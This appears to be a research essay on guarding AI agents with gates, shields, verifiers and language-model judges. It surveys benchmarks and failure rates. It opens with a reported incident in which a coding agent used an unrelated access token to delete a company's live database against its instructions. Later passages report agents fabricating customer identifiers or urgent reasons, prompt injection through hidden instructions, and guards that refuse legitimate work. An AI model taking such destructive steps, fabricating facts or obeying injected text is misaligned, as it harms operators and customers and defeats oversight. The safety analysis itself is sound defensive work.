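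### One request that deleted a database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use to test changes. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single volumeDelete request with the volume's ID. The volume held the live database. Railway deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The agent's instructions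 prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced this.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same request but differs on other points. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits the token creation process didn't make that choice obvious. Crane, writing more than 30 hours after the deletion, believed the backups had been deleted with the volume and the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies for disasters. Railway later restored the data.

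A gate that covered only an approved set of Railway tools would have been bypassed, because the agent wrote its own web request. A gate on the shell would have received a call to curl, a common program for sending web requests, which many coding tasks need. To recognise the deletion, a gate would have had to read the contents of the request. Tether's current version can decrypt web traffic only for simulated services, so it would have identified Railway as the destination but missed the deletion. It could still have refused the request if Railway wasn't among the task's approved hosts.

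Suppose a gate could read the request, and its invariant was that every production volume v must exist or be recoverable:

Live(v) or Recoverable(v).

To refuse the call on these grounds, the model would have needed three facts: that the volume with that number belonged to production, that volumeDelete removed a volume immediately, and that the customer couldn't count on any backup surviving. With them, the predicted state would have violated the invariant.

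A modeller could easily have got the second fact wrong. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour recovery period described in the documentation on volumes applied only to deletions through the website's dashboard. The documentation for direct requests described the deletion as permanent. A modeller who had read only the page on volumes would have marked the database as recoverable, and the gate would have passed the call.

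Default denial needs much less knowledge. If the gate had permitted only requests that add or remove web domains, which was the token's purpose, it would have refused volumeDelete without any information about what the request did or which volume it named. But it would also have stopped the agent from deleting a staging volume when that was the right thing to do.

Railway could enforce a list like this itself, and the limit would then apply whichever route a request took. The tokens Abdelwahab describes can be restricted to a project or an environment, but apparently not to particular operations. Since the incident, Railway has extended the 48-hour recovery period to volumes deleted by direct requests, so the same mistake should do much less damage.

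### Checking the gate against an independent record

Operators can test whether their gate receives everything. Many cloud services and databases can log each change they make and the credentials behind it. An operator could match every change made from the agent's machine or with its credentials to an approval in the gate's log. A change with no approval is a bypass, and one that goes beyond the approved action is a hidden effect. The independent log matters because a tracer that misses an effect also leaves it out of its own records.

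The operator should do this during several months of normal work, and then in a test copy of the system where a capable agent tries to get around the gate. A single unmatched change would disprove effect exclusivity. If neither period produces one, effect exclusivity is a reasonable assumption for that system, at least until someone adds a new tool or credential.

Measuring how many harmless runs default denial stops requires a different test, on tasks that nobody used to tune the policy, including some with background processes and databases. If Tether still stopped only about 5% of harmless runs, default denial would be practical for general coding agents. If it stopped half, this kind of gate would mainly suit agents with a short list of narrow tools. The second result seems more likely on the current evidence.

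## Do the written rules say what people mean?

A gate that has an accurate model and receives every action can still approve something its owner wanted to forbid if someone wrote the rule wrongly. The induction argument doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the specification as written. Dantas and colleagues use the term false assurance for cases where the checker reports no violation in an unsafe plan. This can be worse than no check, because people may stop looking for the problem.

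### "Hosts A can reach hosts B"

Mahajan, in *Network verification*, lists lessons from building Batfish. One concerns operators who want to check that "hosts A can reach hosts B". If A is a group of web front ends and B the back-end servers they depend on, the operator means that every front end can reach every back end. With ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "at least one", that is

∀a ∈ A ∀b ∈ B Reach(a, b).

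If A is a group of applications and B a group of DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, each application needs only one server that works:

∀a ∈ A ∃b ∈ B Reach(a, b).

Suppose each group has two machines, with direct connections between all four cross-group pairs and no other routes. An agent proposes to close the connection from a₁ to b₂. Afterwards a₁ can still reach b₁, so the "at least one" formula holds, but the "every" formula is false. A gate that applies the "every" formula to DNS servers would therefore block a harmless clean-up, while applying the "at least one" formula to back ends would let the agent cut a front end off from a server it needs.

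Mahajan also mentions networks where "some" collector, a machine that gathers status data, must reach the infrastructure. Even this is ambiguous, because it could mean that a single collector must reach every device or that each device must be within reach of at least one collector.

With prohibitions, the wrong reading can expose data. "The internet can't reach the payroll servers" should mean it can't reach any of them, but putting "not" in front of the "every" formula forbids only the case where the internet reaches all of them. With two payroll servers, the gate would allow the agent to expose either one, as long as the other stayed closed.

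Batfish's developers responded by writing a separate ready-made check for each use. This works well in networks, where the same few requests keep coming up, but the operator still has to pick the right check.

### How accurately language models translate

Language models now draft many formal rules, including those in AWS Greenlight. Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck of the field, and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations captured the intended meaning.

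Those two numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8% when given no examples. Gemma 2 27B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 34.2% after extra training on the benchmark's own data. The team also tested o1-mini and two smaller Gemma models.

The models had to translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task has two files. The benchmark supplies the domain file, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the model writes the problem file, which gives the starting state and the goal. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some of the 145,918 descriptions spell out every fact, while others summarize, for instance by giving the goal as all the blocks in one tower.

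Many different files can describe the same task, so Zuo and colleagues compare the files' meanings instead of their text. For each goal, their program adds every fact that must be true once the goal is reached. It then turns the two files being compared into graphs and looks for a one-to-one match between their objects. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% of the files were therefore solvable but described the wrong task.

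The 24.8% figure is a poor guide to safety rules today. The benchmark tests starting states and goals, not prohibitions. Many of the errors were also matters of format: the models kept declaring object types that the domain file didn't use, and accuracy rose a lot when the team ignored this. More importantly, newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran about 60 Planetarium problems through each of three models:

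| Model | Correct on first try | Correct after up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 100% |

Planetarium's descriptions are fairly formal, but models can also translate looser language. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six scored above 92%, and the best reached 96%. Ambiguous wording caused some of the failures.

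The few errors that remain can be hard to notice. Rosa and colleagues accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain file, led to a plan that a separate validator confirmed, and passed a language model's check against the description. All 59 of GPT-5.5's final files passed, but four did not match the intended task. The language model's verdicts were also unreliable. People who inspected 24 outputs from the GPT-4.1 mini experiments agreed with the verdict on only 13.

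Harder tasks are more worrying, though the evidence is less clear. On tasks involving time or numerical quantities, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference file in only 7% to 25% of cases, while at least 93% of their files passed the checks. A file can differ from the reference and still be right, so these figures don't give an error rate. For temporal logic, which expresses rules such as "log in before reading data", Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks, although many of those studies used older models.

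Even a good translator will probably get at least one rule wrong in a long policy. If it gets each rule right 96% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all the rules in a 50-rule policy right only 13% of the time.

### VeriGuard: clarify, test, then prove

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a Google system that tries to catch such errors before the gate starts work. The user types a request, for example that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model then writes a Python function to enforce it, along with formal constraints on what must be true before and after the function runs. Three stages of correction follow:

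1. **Clarification.** A language model looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions in the draft and puts questions to the user. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible answers itself.
2. **Testing.** A language model writes test cases, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. **Proof.** A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another revision.

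Suppose the draft function accepts any address that ends in "example.com", which also lets through eve@notexample.com. A test with that address would reveal the mistake, but the proof would not if the model had made the same mistake in the constraint, because the function would then satisfy the constraint. Now suppose the company has a mailing list that forwards messages to outside suppliers. Whether the agent may write to it depends on what the user wants, so the clarification stage could settle this if the question comes up. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to check the constraints by hand.

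The VeriGuard team tested its system on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to hijack an agent through methods such as hiding instructions in its data or tampering with its memory. Without a defence, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model behind the agent, and with VeriGuard none did. The team then added the stages one at a time for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first draft of the policy cut the success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before the team added the proof. The proof may catch errors that these attacks didn't exploit, but the benchmark gives no evidence of that.

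On another benchmark, which has rules about what certain users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of the forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate. So some errors survived all three stages. This may be partly because a language model reads the agent's text at run time and fills in the function's arguments. If it misreads the text, a correct function receives the wrong input.

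### Rules that never apply

A rule can hold simply because nothing ever triggers it. Consider a rule against deleting any storage volume with the label "production":

Production(v) → not Delete(v).

If the company's live volumes are labeled "prod" instead, Production(v) is false for all of them, and the agent can delete every one without breaking the rule. This problem is called vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer et al. (2001) with an efficient way to detect it, and reports that commercial model checkers now check for it routinely, while the hand-written gates around most AI agents have no equivalent check. For the volume rule, a program could search the model for any volume with Production(v) true and warn the rule's author if it finds none.

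Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specification for their verified gate, and tried to prevent them from writing empty rules. A model that has the gate's source code might write a rule that only describes what the code already does, which the code would always satisfy. They therefore gave the rule-writing step only the interface and a template for the rules. Later steps had the code but could not weaken the rules.

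The specification then had to pass three tests. First, it had to parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Second, the proof had to fail when the pipeline removed nearly all the content of the inductive invariant, because a proof that still succeeded would have required almost nothing. Third, the proof had to fail when a language model introduced a plausible modelling error.

An empty rule still passed all three tests and the final proof. It came from a comparison run on a document-retrieval agent, in which the rule-writing step had access to the source code. The template had no field for the agent's main effects, and the model left the nearest field blank. The resulting rule applied to every entry in a record that never had any entries, so it was true in every state. When the model had no access to the code, it put those effects into a field meant for something similar, and the rule had content.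 Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each safety rule has something to apply to in some reachable state. This check would catch the blank field and the "production" label, but not a rule that applies to the wrong volumes.

### Replaying old calls and comparing readings

Greenlight can replay recorded calls against a draft policy, but this mainly exposes rules that are too strict. Rules that are too lenient are much harder to find this way. For example, if no agent has ever tried to delete the company's live database, replaying the log won't show whether the policy would allow it.

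A solver can generate the missing cases with the same kind of query that compares an old policy with a new one. When a sentence has two plausible readings, F and G, the query "F and not G" produces a situation where they differ, such as the one where a₁ has lost its connection to b₂. The author can then say whether that situation is acceptable, which is probably easier than choosing between two formulas.

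None of this finds a rule that nobody thought to write. For networks, Mahajan suggests measuring coverage. The tool NetCov traces which lines of the configuration a set of tests depends on, and lines that no test depends on may control behaviour that nobody has specified. He also points out that operators often can't state everything a network should do but can state the purpose of a particular change, such as making one new subnet reachable. A checker can then compare the network before and after the change. The Alibaba operator who required all other routes to stay the same found the "ip-prefix" mistake this way. For an office agent, the purpose of an action has to come from the user's request, which is usually informal.

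### Google's language-model judge

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview since November 2026, use that request directly. Administrators write rules in plain English, and according to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the system does not translate them into a policy language. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to a language-model judge, along with the rules, the user's request and the conversation so far. The judge decides whether the call fits the request and obeys the rules. If the call fails either test, it does not run and the agent receives a refusal.

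Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of a finance agent that may send unreleased results only to company addresses before the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

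A logical check would have trouble with both decisions. It has no exact test for whether a message reveals the results, especially if the message paraphrases them. It could follow labels, as Tether does, but that would also stop harmless messages. This agent is allowed to delete drafts, so the check could tell that this deletion is wrong only from the user's request.

The judge can also consider a rule's purpose. One of Google's sample rules forbids automatic refunds of more than $75. Suppose a customer wants $89 back, and the agent pays $45 and then $44. A formula that limits each refund allows both payments. A formula that limits the total for each order blocks the second, but whoever writes it has to anticipate split refunds. A judge that sees the whole conversation might recognise the split without a special rule.

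The judge can also miss a forbidden action. Google warns that the verdicts are probabilistic and may vary. If the judge misses 1% of attempts at a forbidden action, and the misses are independent, an agent that makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A wrong formula fails in the same way every time, so an agent that finds the gap can keep using it, but correcting the formula once closes the gap.

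The judge has no environment model either. It would probably approve opening the test server to the internet if nothing in the conversation mentioned the old link to the payroll database. Google recommends putting any fact that a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, into the agent's instructions. The judge also doesn't check streamed responses, so an operator who depends on it has to turn streaming off.

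Writing the rules in plain English doesn't remove the ambiguity. A judge that applies "hosts A can reach hosts B" must also choose an interpretation, and its choice could vary between calls. Google Cloud's *Best practices* advises authors to state exact limits and avoid contradictory rules.

Miculicich and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving a language model the same information as VeriGuard and asking it for a verdict instead of a function. This judge also stopped every attack. Agents guarded by it finished 40% to 68% of their tasks on average, compared with 57% to 85% for agents guarded by VeriGuard. The gap may not be due to better rules, because VeriGuard's own score depended heavily on how it handled violations. In the website test, AGrail, which relies on a language model's judgement, was 98.4% accurate, compared with 95.1% for VeriGuard using the same underlying model.

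Operators can require each call to pass both checks. As long as refusing a call is safe, the proof still holds after adding the judge, because the judge can only block calls that the logical check would have allowed. However, more of the agent's calls will be refused. It makes sense to use logic for amounts, recipients, reachability and the order of steps, and the judge for the content of messages and the user's intent.

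### A test on real policies

A better comparison would use policies that companies already apply, such as refund rules and network access rules. The employees who apply them would label a few thousand calls as allowed or forbidden without seeing the formal version. Many of these calls should be borderline, and a capable agent should add more by searching for calls that pass a check but defeat its purpose. The logical gate and the judge would then rule on the same calls, with the judge run several times. The researchers would count wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked calls separately. At least two employees should label each call. Where they disagree, the company has to decide what its policy is before anyone can formalise it.

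The logical gate will probably do better on amounts and permissions, and the judge on content and intent. The share of forbidden calls in each group is much less certain. If nine-tenths of them break rules that people can formalise and agree on, a proof covers most of what the company wants to prevent, but if only a third do, the company's safety depends mainly on the judge.

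## Does blocking unsafe steps produce safe, finished tasks?

An agent behind a gate can obey every rule and still get nothing done. The safe success rate measures safety and completion together:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken ÷ all tasks attempted

This rate can stay low even when a gate blocks nearly every bad action. In the invented example below, an agent attempts the same 100 tasks with and without a gate. With the gate, it proposes 200 forbidden actions, many of them repeats. The gate blocks 190 of these (95%), and the other 10 get through, each in a different task.

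| Outcome (invented counts) | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 10 | 14 |
| Completed, rule broken | 40 | 6 |
| Not completed, no rule broken | 10 | 76 |
| Not completed, rule broken | 40 | 4 |

Blocking unsafe steps reduces the number of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule from 80 to 10, but the safe success rate rises only from 10% to 14%. After a step is blocked, the agent rarely finds a permitted way to finish the task.

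A gate that blocks only forbidden actions can't lower the safe success rate by itself. If the agent would have finished a task without breaking a rule, the gate blocks nothing and the run doesn't change. So if safe success falls after someone installs a gate, the likely causes are wrong refusals or some other change to the agent, such as a longer prompt.

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured safe success on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records through tools, and it succeeds if the final database is correct. The team tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

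The study compared three designs. In the first, the agent's tool calls run immediately. The second adds a planning step and a verifier that reviews each action, and the third also gives the verifier the company's written policy. The verifier is the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. A script checked the 2,970 runs for three kinds of violation: changing records before an identity check, acting without the customer's explicit consent, and using made-up identifiers.

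| Model and tasks | Safe success, no gate | Safe success, verifier with policy | All completed, no gate | All completed, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of forbidden proposals. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in seven of the eight settings with a verifier and was 5.3% in the other.

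Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can recognise violations but agents can't recover from a refusal. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and then looped or stalled. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased overall success by only two percentage points, and raising it to 80 added nothing more.

Agents did sometimes recover from a blocked step. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking before confirming who the customer was. The verifier blocked the step and gave the reason, so the agent asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, then completed the change.

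But the details suggest that the main problem was the agents' poor ability to complete tasks, rather than blocking. Safe success was already close to zero without a gate. In runs with a verifier, agents completed only 21.3% of tasks when there were no refusals or tool errors, and 18.7% when there were refusals but no tool errors.

The verifier's instructions also allow the most common violation, using a made-up identifier, which GPT-OSS-20B did in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run without a gate, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool gave the agent access to an account. The verifier's prompt has it approve all such lookups because the agent needs them to identify the customer.

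So the 94.1% must refer to a narrower set of violations than the audit's. If the verifier had also blocked 94.1% of the made-up identifiers, the logs would show about 16 refusals for every one that got through, and they contain far fewer. Sah and colleagues propose accepting an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier tool result. An ordinary program could check this reliably, though it would also have to accept details that the customer supplies.

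The original paper uses "verifier tax" to mean the added computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain agent, partly because of the extra planning step.

### How much weight the finding can bear

Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim starts at High and drops a level for each of four problems: weak methods, conflicting results, unrealistic test conditions and too little data. The lowest grade, Very Low, means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The verifier tax gets this grade because it rests on one study of one benchmark, with no confidence interval for the main figures. Six of the other eight claims are also graded Very Low, including the claim that some gates achieve 100% compliance.

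Dantas and colleagues write in their table that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but in the original results, safe success was never lower with a verifier than without one. They also say that agents invent identifiers to get around blocks, but the "John Doe" lookup happened when there was no gate.

They suggest that refusals might throw an agent off course because its training data may contain few of them. A refusal then puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes, and those mistakes lead to even less familiar situations. None of the studies they reviewed tests this explanation, but if it is right, training agents on tasks with refusals should help.

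The review had found no replication as of its last search in August 2026. It mentions a benchmark of web, phone and household agents in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. The benchmark didn't block unsafe steps before execution, so this result shows that completing tasks safely is hard but isn't evidence that blocking fails.

He and colleagues have since run something closer to an independent test, using newer models, a later version of the same benchmark (τ²-bench), and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and a terminal. They compared an agent that had the policy only in its prompt with the same agent behind each of three guards that check one step at a time. One guard is a language-model judge, and the other two use written rules.

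| Agent and tasks | Safe success, no gate | Safe success, best of three guards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 46.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Stronger models score far above 5% on the customer-service tasks, so that figure mostly reflects the weak models in the first study. The broader finding, that blocking unsafe steps often doesn't lead to safe, finished tasks, has stronger support. The study in the table tested four models, including the two shown, on three sets of tasks. Even the best guard raised safe success in only four of the 12 combinations of model and task set, three of them on airline tasks. On retail tasks, all three guards lowered Opus 4.6's safe success, probably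 because of wrong refusals or excessive caution.

### Where step-by-step checks fall short

Many rules concern the order of actions. For example, an airline agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of it. A gate can enforce this by keeping a record of past calls. Rules that require the agent to act are harder to enforce. One of the Toolathlon rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't make the agent do this, but it can block the agent from declaring the task finished until it has.

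A blocked agent may also try another route. If the model covers that route, the gate tests the result in the same way, so the induction holds however many times the agent tries. Looking further ahead doesn't help with a route the model omits, because the gate would still be using the same incomplete model.

Refusals can also leave the agent with no permitted way to finish. Suppose an agent has $1,000 to book a flight and a hotel, and the only flight costs $600. It first books a $500 hotel that it can't cancel. This breaks no rule, but the gate then has to refuse the flight, so the agent can't finish the task.

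A plain shield would also allow the $500 hotel. The agent would still be in the winning region, because it can stay within budget forever by buying nothing else. To prevent the dead end, the shield's game has to require finishing the task to win, much as the supervisor in the cat-and-mouse maze kept a way home open for both animals. The shield would then refuse any hotel that costs more than $400.

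So look-ahead can in principle handle rules about order and prevent dead ends, provided the model includes the history and the goal. It can't handle missing routes, and although it keeps a path to the goal open, the agent still has to find it.

### Telling the agent what to do next

*MENTOR* describes a shield that gives the agent advice with each refusal. Its main example is a company's travel manual, which says to check the distance before any booking and never to fly less than 500 km. The agent must also complete the requested booking. With W for "unless and until", G for "at every step" and F for "at some point", the rules for one route are

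¬(train ∨ flight) W checked

G(short → G ¬flight)

F(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed).

As with other shields, software finds the unsafe calls by solving a game between the agent and its environment. It also marks calls that make progress on an unfinished duty. A separate solver checks each call's arguments, since these can include any text or number.

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent tries to book a train straight away. The shield blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance. The distance is 700 km, so flying is allowed. The agent then tries to book business class, which the manual permits only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. The shield blocks this too, and the solver suggests economy. The shield won't let the agent finish until a booking is confirmed or the agent reaches its call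 limit.

Without the shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. With other guards, they often repeated the same blocked call.

The researchers ran each task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. This is a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes five runs in a row only 59% of the time. On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, the shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 55% to 64%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 21% to 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 23% to 26%.

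On the banking tasks of another benchmark, AgentOrca, the older Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76%, and the stronger Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90%. On some harder tasks, Llama 3.1 struggled to follow the written advice. A second version therefore changes the probabilities of the model's next words, so that it can't write the name of an unsafe tool and is more likely to write the name of a useful one. This raised Llama's scores from about 5–20% to 30–60%.

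The shield adds negligible delay, and the language model that reads the request and tool results for it costs at most 1.2 cents per task. But the shield doesn't work for tasks that involve a conversation with a person, so these results aren't directly comparable with those of the verifier-tax study.

Soteria (He et al.) does handle conversations. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and branches. A program verifier then checks that every call has valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every path through it obeys the policy. For example, it rejects a cancellation plan that never checks whether the customer has already flown. After a rejection, the planner gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times.

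The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive. It can depart from the plan, but the gate still checks every call. If the gate refuses a call, the agent can look for another permitted branch.

With Soteria, Opus 4.6 safely completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks, far more than with step-by-step guards. GPT-5.4-mini reached 60.0% and 35.1%. On Toolathlon, the two models reached only 18.6% and 11.6%, so a verified plan doesn't make up for an agent's lack of ability.

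The researchers found no violations in any run with Soteria, but they scored compliance using the same rules that Soteria enforces, some of which they corrected while auditing the results. The result therefore shows that the gate works as designed, but not that the rules captured the whole policy.

The test of the separate parts is more informative. With a verified plan but no gate, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of airline tasks, but its safe success rate was only 38%. Adding the gate raised safe success to 62% and left completion unchanged. So blocking unsafe steps can produce safe, finished tasks when the agent has a plan to return to. But every version in this test included a plan, so the results don't show how well the gate would work alone.

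Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 with no gate to $0.80, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cut their cost from $0.97 to $0.43 by reducing wasted steps.

### Repairing a system that already breaks the rules

Advice can't help if the gate blocks every useful action. This happens when the system already violates its rules and no single action can fix every violation, as in the network with eight faults. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated power grid with overloaded lines.

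The gate tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and gives one of three verdicts. The action passes if it clears every overload. It counts as safe progress if some overloads remain but no new line is overloaded and no existing overload worsens by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise it fails, and the agent has to propose another action.

A simpler gate that accepts any action that doesn't increase the total overload can let one line get much closer to failure. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the gate would accept it because the total falls from 20 to 19.1.

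Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score avoids this problem. Suppose that in state s, line A is overloaded by 2 units, and in state t, lines A and B are each overloaded by 0.9. Moving from s to t adds an overload on B, and moving from t to s makes A worse, so the gate should block both moves. But under any score, one of the states is at least as good as the other, so a gate that allows every move that doesn't worsen the score will allow at least one of these moves.

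In the main comparison, the language model Qwen3-14B tried to repair three grids, seven times each. It recovered the grid in none of the 21 runs with a gate that accepted only complete repairs, in nine with the best gate based on total overload, and in all 21 with SiLR. On a wider set of 24 grids with five runs each, the same three gates led to 0, 96 and 120 recoveries in 120 runs. The total-overload gate's success rate was therefore 80% on the wider set, compared with 43% in the main comparison. Each check took 17.5 to 30 milliseconds.

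An action that changes nothing still counts as "safe progress." In a second test, on managing buildings' energy use, Gemma-3-12B recovered in only 10 of 15 runs. In the scenario where it got stuck, the gate had approved every action the model proposed. The gate also lets each overload grow by about 5% per step, which can compound to as much as 48% over eight steps. The guarantee holds only if the simulator matches the real grid.

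With broken rules in place of overloaded lines, the same test could let an agent fix the network's eight faults one by one.

### Warning the agent before a violation

An early warning can leave the agent more ways to recover than a refusal at the last moment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from past runs how often an agent moves from one kind of situation to another. From this it builds a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. It uses the chain to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and acts if this falls below a threshold.

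In one example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The monitor estimates an 86% chance of staying safe, below the 90% threshold, so it adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The agent can then turn off the stove before leaving.

In tests on household tasks, warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion further. These figures don't show how many tasks the agent completed safely, because some of the tasks it no longer completed may have been ones it used to complete unsafely.

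The monitor also works with agents that aren't language models. In a driving simulator, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, though in some scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. Each check took under 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

Wang and colleagues learned each driving model from only 30 runs, too few for a formal guarantee. The predictions also depend on how a particular agent usually behaves, so they may be wrong after an update. The monitor could give early warnings, while a shield, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's habits, blocks any unsafe steps the agent still attempts.

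### When an approved action goes wrong

A task can also fail because of an action the gate approved. Althoubi calls it a silent failure when an approved action has the wrong effect and raises no error. The silent failure rate is the share of approved actions that fail this way. A gate can lower this rate by refusing doubtful actions, but it will then refuse some good ones too.

Althoubi measured this trade-off for edits to files that had changed since the agent read them. One method, which edits the text that best resembles the passage the agent wants to replace, made 97.7% of single edits correctly and put the other 2.3% in the wrong place. A stricter method, which refuses when a match is weak or ambiguous, made only 51% of single edits correctly, but it made just one silent error in 8,320 trials across all the tests.

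Suppose a task needs ten independent edits of this kind. With the first method, there is about a 21% chance that at least one goes silently wrong. With the strict method, silent errors are very unlikely, but the chance that all ten go through without a refusal is only about 0.1%. The agent therefore has to recover from refusals in almost every such task, which it can often do by rereading the file and resubmitting the edit.

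For shell commands, Althoubi suggests a check that blocks commands that are certainly invalid, such as those with broken syntax, and only warns about options it doesn't recognise. Blocking alone catches half of the invalid commands in the benchmark and refuses no valid ones. The warnings catch most of the rest but also appear on 7% of valid commands. A typical check takes 2.55 milliseconds.

These checks assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. They test whether a command or edit is well formed and goes to the right place, so a valid command that deletes a database would pass. The errors in the tests were also artificial. The only real model output was 42 commands and nine edits, all valid, so it is still unknown how often agents make such mistakes in practice.

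### An experiment that would settle it

Each of these systems has its own tasks, rules and scoring, so we can't tell from their results which part of a design matters most. A better experiment would give the same agent the same tasks under five conditions: no gate, a gate that only refuses, a gate that also gives its reason, a gate that suggests a permitted next step, and the same gate with a verified plan. The researchers would fix the rules before the first run and use them in every condition.

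People who didn't work on the gate should use the system's final state as well as its logs to judge whether each task was complete and whether the agent broke the policy. This would catch silent failures and gaps in the rules. The researchers should report all four outcomes from the table of invented counts, along with wrong refusals, delay and cost.

The experiment also needs more tasks than most of these studies used. With 50 tasks and a safe success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to three points takes more than 1,000 tasks. The tasks should include some where a tempting early step leads to a dead end, some that start with a rule already broken, and some that the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. In the last group, the agent should stop and explain why.

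If a gate that only refuses unsafe steps brings the share of tasks the agent finishes safely close to its overall success rate without a gate, blocking is enough for that agent. If only the suggestions or the verified plan bring it that close, the agent needs guidance as well as a gate. If the share stays low in every condition, the agent isn't good enough at the tasks.

The researchers should repeat the test with a weak model and a strong one, because the evidence conflicts on whether stronger agents need less help. On banking tasks, MENTOR's advice helped Llama 3.1 much more than Qwen3.6, but on retail tasks, Soteria's plans gave the most help to Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that study.
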